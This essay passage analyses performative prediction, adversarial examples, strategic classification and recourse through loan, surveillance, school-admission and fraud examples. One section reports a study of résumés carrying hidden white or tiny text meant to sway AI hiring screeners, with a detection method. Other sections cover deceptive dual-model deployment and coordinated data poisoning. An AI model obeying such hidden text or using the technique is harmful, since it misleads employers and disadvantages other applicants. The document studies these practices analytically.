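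Defenders of the framework can reply that anyone can score the same data with a different loss. Góis and colleagues did so when they counted the harm of an undeserved approval. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner want performativity to become a criterion for judging systems, alongside accuracy. But the data don't include effort, so someone has to measure it separately. The standard terms also still refer to the deployer's interests, so a rule can be "optimal" while imposing a heavy social burden.

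The same change can be both an adversarial example and recourse, as when a person alters her photographs so that a facial recognition system cannot identify her. Freiesleben would call the altered photograph an adversarial example, because she is still the same person and the system's answer is wrong. Creager and Zemel (2021), in *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action*, call it recourse when people use imperceptible changes to make a "nefarious online surveillance tool" less accurate. Performative risk counts the failure to identify her as an error, so a deployer that retrains to reduce this risk restores the surveillance.

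The formula would be the same if she were a kidnapper avoiding the police. Neither it nor any of the rival definitions specifies who may hide from whom, and it would be unfair to fault the formula for that. But calling the model that identifies both her and the kidnapper "optimal" makes it easy to forget that someone has to decide who may hide.

### Rare changes with large effects

A single fraudster can cause a large loss while hardly changing the distribution. One forged application among 100,000 raises the lender's error rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, but the fraudster may have taken £5 million.

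If the lender measured its loss in pounds instead of errors, the fraud would add £50 to the average loss per application. Retraining still wouldn't help, because the next model would have only one such example to learn from. Worst-case training could protect the lender in advance, but it would mean treating every applicant as a possible forger. Checking the documents behind very large loans would probably protect the lender better, but a theory of how distributions respond to models gives no particular reason to consider doing so.

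A change that many people make can still be rare enough to have little effect on an average. At the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Mohan Zhang of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and colleagues presented a study of people who hide text in their résumés to influence automated screening. The text may be white on white or too small to read, but software that extracts text from the file still finds it. *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that the team examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment service hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%.

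More than 90% of the résumés flagged for hidden text in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) contained no commands, only extra information such as lists of skills, which can also influence older software that matches keywords. The share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. These figures seem inconsistent with Nordqvist's description of the hidden text as instructions to AI systems and the practice as spreading rapidly. The detection methods make some mistakes, and the study did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone.

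If hidden text does help an applicant, the effect on an employer's error rate is at most about one percentage point. The effect on other applicants could be much larger. If each of 100 people competing for one job independently has a 1% chance of using hidden text, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and that person could take the place of someone better qualified.

Hidden text resembles both an attack and strategic classification. People cannot see the change, as with the panda, but the applicant wants a job and does not care whether the software errs. Some applicants may even have the skills they hide. One of the team's detection methods compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. This works because the file retains evidence of how someone altered it, whereas a list of the applicant's skills would not.

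### Who chose the change, and who knew about it

If the lender tells the rejected applicant to raise her credit indicator by 1.6, she can do so, get the loan, and still have only a 13% chance of repaying it. She has then gamed the model by following the lender's advice. Nobody has attacked the model, but if the change counts as small, 87 out of 100 such approvals also meet Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example.

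Another applicant with the same figures might work out the same change herself, and a third might forge the credit file. All three give the lender the same features and have the same chance of repaying, so the distribution map does not distinguish between them. A court or a regulator would, since the lender recommended the first change, might have tolerated the second, and would have forbidden the third.

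A modeler can restore part of this information by making the map depend on the lender's advice policy as well as its model. The framework allows such additions but does not show that they are missing, so the modeler must already know that authorship matters to include it in the map.

The standard theory also assumes that people respond to the model the deployer uses. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. An institution publishes one model, θ_D, and makes its decisions with another, θ_M. People respond to the published model, so the institution's risk is the expected loss of θ_M on D(θ_D), the data distribution that θ_D induces.

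The example of the lender with two groups of borrowers shows how publishing one model and privately using another can lower the lender's risk. The repayment rates were 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. Suppose people respond to the predictions they see, perhaps because a good score encourages them and a bad one discourages them. When the lender published the model it used, the best choice was θ = 1/3, with a performative risk of about 0.183. If it instead publishes a model with θ = 0.5, the published predictions are that everyone in the first group will repay and nobody in the second will. The actual rates become 80% and 20%, which the private model predicts exactly, and the lender's risk falls to 0.16. In the second group, 20% now repay, down from 23% when the lender published the model it used.

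(The paper's own solution sets the published θ to 1. With these numbers the lender would be announcing repayment chances of 150% and −50%, which applicants might question.)

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that separating the model an institution publishes from the one it uses never raises the lowest achievable risk. When the loss is strongly convex, separating them lowers that risk whenever the best honest model is not stable, because the institution can publish that model, wait for people to respond, and privately retrain on the resulting data.

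In simulations with credit data, deception gave the institution higher accuracy than honest deployment. The researchers then added a penalty for the distance between the two models, to represent the risk that users notice and leave. Penalties weak enough to preserve good performance left the models far apart, so they conclude that institutions' self-restraint will not protect users and that regulation is necessary.

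Distance is an imperfect measure of deception, though. A lender might publish a simplified model to help applicants understand its decisions, or keep some details private to prevent gaming. An honest simplification and a model designed to mislead applicants get the same score if they are equally far from the model the lender uses.

A deployer can also manipulate the advice. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models whose recourse appeared to require about the same effort from two groups, such as men and women. They trained each model together with a small secret change to the input. When they applied this change to members of the favoured group, the usual search found much easier recourse. In one example, altering a man's age by half a year was enough.

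The manipulation works because these searches improve a score step by step and may stop at a nearby solution even when an easier one exists. The model's owner can shape the model so that searches from the original records stop at a solution requiring large changes, while searches from the altered records do not. Across loan and crime data, the changes required for recourse became 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, with no loss of accuracy. Starting the search from randomly shifted points, using fewer features or using simpler models made the manipulation harder.

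Here the institution itself uses an adversarial change to alter a person's record, and that person benefits. An auditor who examined only the model's accuracy and the recourse for the original records would find nothing wrong. The deployer's performative risk would not reveal the unfairness either.

### Telling gaming from improvement

People who change their features strategically may be gaming the model or improving themselves, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, and a distribution map needs a causal model to represent the difference. A lender therefore cannot learn from the framework whether its applicants are improving and has to supply that information itself.

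This objection applies equally to the alternatives. Miller and colleagues' definition of gaming is explicitly causal, and Freiesleben's test needs the true label of the altered input. A lender that retrains does have one advantage, because it can eventually see which borrowers repay, and few of those who raised only their credit indicators will.

The lender can learn this only by making loans that mostly won't be repaid. It also has to know which borrowers changed their figures, and how. The features alone don't show this, but a record of the advice it gave would help.

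### People who change their data together

Recourse usually concerns one person and a fixed model, but Creager and Zemel imagine a school district that retrains its model every year. The model assigns pupils to one of two high schools, the first of which offers more advanced courses. Ambitious pupils from one neighbourhood want to go there, but the model sends them to the second school because they have few extracurricular activities. Each of them could take up more activities, or the pupils already at the first school could all under-report theirs so that next year's model learns to ignore activities.

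Security researchers use the term data poisoning for changing the training data to influence a model. Creager and Zemel call it collective recourse when the aim is to help someone get a better decision. They describe it as users choosing the distribution map, which the standard theory takes as given. The users also move first and the model responds, which reverses the usual order.

One experiment compared moving a single input with having a group coordinate changes to the training data to help that input. It used measurements of 150 flowers and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that assigns each input to the class whose average is nearest. The coordinated changes helped the chosen input more at every limit on how far an input could move. However, the limit applied to each group member separately, so the group could make far more change in total than the individual. The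 group also knew exactly how the model learned. The experiment shows that coordination can work, but not that it uses people's effort efficiently.

A result that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review suggests that even small groups can have influence. Suppose a share α of the people in the training data add the same rare signal to their inputs, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and pair it with the label they want. If a share ξ of everyone else's inputs already carries the signal, and the deployer learns the most accurate classifier, then adding the signal to a new input produces the desired prediction with probability of at least

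1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

With α = 1% and ξ = 0.1%, this is about 90%. Versions of the theorem for groups that cannot change labels and for deployers that learn imperfectly give weaker guarantees.

The common framing helps most in this case. The pupils who under-report their activities are not trying to change the predictions made about them, so a definition based on one altered input and its prediction would miss their purpose. But a map that depends only on the model cannot represent their decision to organise, because the same model would lead to different data if they had never met.

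### The cases compared

The table sets the hard cases side by side. In the last row, "applicants" means the borrowers in the two groups.

| Case | True label | Who chooses the change | Whose interests it affects | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the lender's advice to raise a credit indicator | Unchanged | The lender | The applicant gets a loan that she will probably not repay, and the lender bears the loss | Everyone who receives the advice |
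| Altering photographs to avoid recognition | Unchanged | The person in them | She gains privacy, and the operator loses track of her | One person or many |
| Forging one large loan application | Unchanged | The fraudster | The fraudster gains and the lender loses | One application |
| Hiding text in a résumé | Unchanged | The applicant | The applicant may gain at the expense of rivals and the employer | About 1% of résumés |
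| Under-reporting activities together | Unchanged | The group | Later pupils gain, perhaps at the expense of others who want the same places | Much of a school |
| Publishing one model and using another | May change | The deployer, through what it publishes | The deployer gains, and some applicants become less likely to repay | Everyone who sees the published model |

The true label stays the same in five of these six cases, so it cannot be used to tell an obedient applicant from a forger, or either from a person avoiding surveillance. The cases differ in who chose the change and whom it affects, which a standard distribution map does not represent. Scale is the only property in the table that the map represents well.

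### Grouping by mathematics and keeping motives apart

Vorobeychik makes a more modest connection between these subjects. They share one search problem, and he considers many of the distinctions researchers draw between them "more superficial than substantive". But he keeps their motivations separate: security for attacks, incentives for strategic classification, and fairness and transparency for recourse and counterfactual explanations.

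His classification also separates changes to a finished model's input from changes to its training data. The fraudster and the applicants with hidden text change the input, while the pupils change the training data. Performative prediction represents both with one map, although they require different defences. A lender can verify a suspicious application, but the school district would have to find out whether a whole year's records are misleading.

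Distinguishing the motives raises questions that the shared formula would not. A malware writer has no reason to be honest, but a lender might hope to design a rule under which every applicant reports her true figures. The revelation principle in economics holds that if people can misreport freely, some rule under which they report honestly can achieve whatever a manipulable rule achieves. Vorobeychik reports a proof by Zhang and Conitzer that this fails for classification unless misreporting is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

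In the loan example, the lender wants to accept only applicants whose true score is at least 0. If each applicant can inflate her score by up to 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 achieves this. A rule that gave creditworthy applicants no reason to inflate their scores would have to accept anyone who reported 0, but then an applicant with a true score of −0.3 would report 0 and be accepted too. The lender therefore has to use a rule that makes some creditworthy applicants inflate their scores.

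People may misreport labels in the training data so that a linear regression model fits them better. A deployer can remove this incentive by minimising the sum of absolute errors, and no group can then gain by misreporting together. This would not stop the pupils Creager and Zemel describe, who misreport features instead of labels and do it for someone else's benefit.

Vorobeychik's approach also has gaps. He describes how to train against changes to the data, but not whether repeated deployment and retraining converges. His scheme has no obvious place for a deployer that publishes one model and uses another, because it classifies changes to data, not changes to people's beliefs about the model. He also assigns motives to whole fields. He describes security research as concerned with malicious people who have antisocial aims, but a person hiding from surveillance may use the same methods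 for reasons that many would defend.
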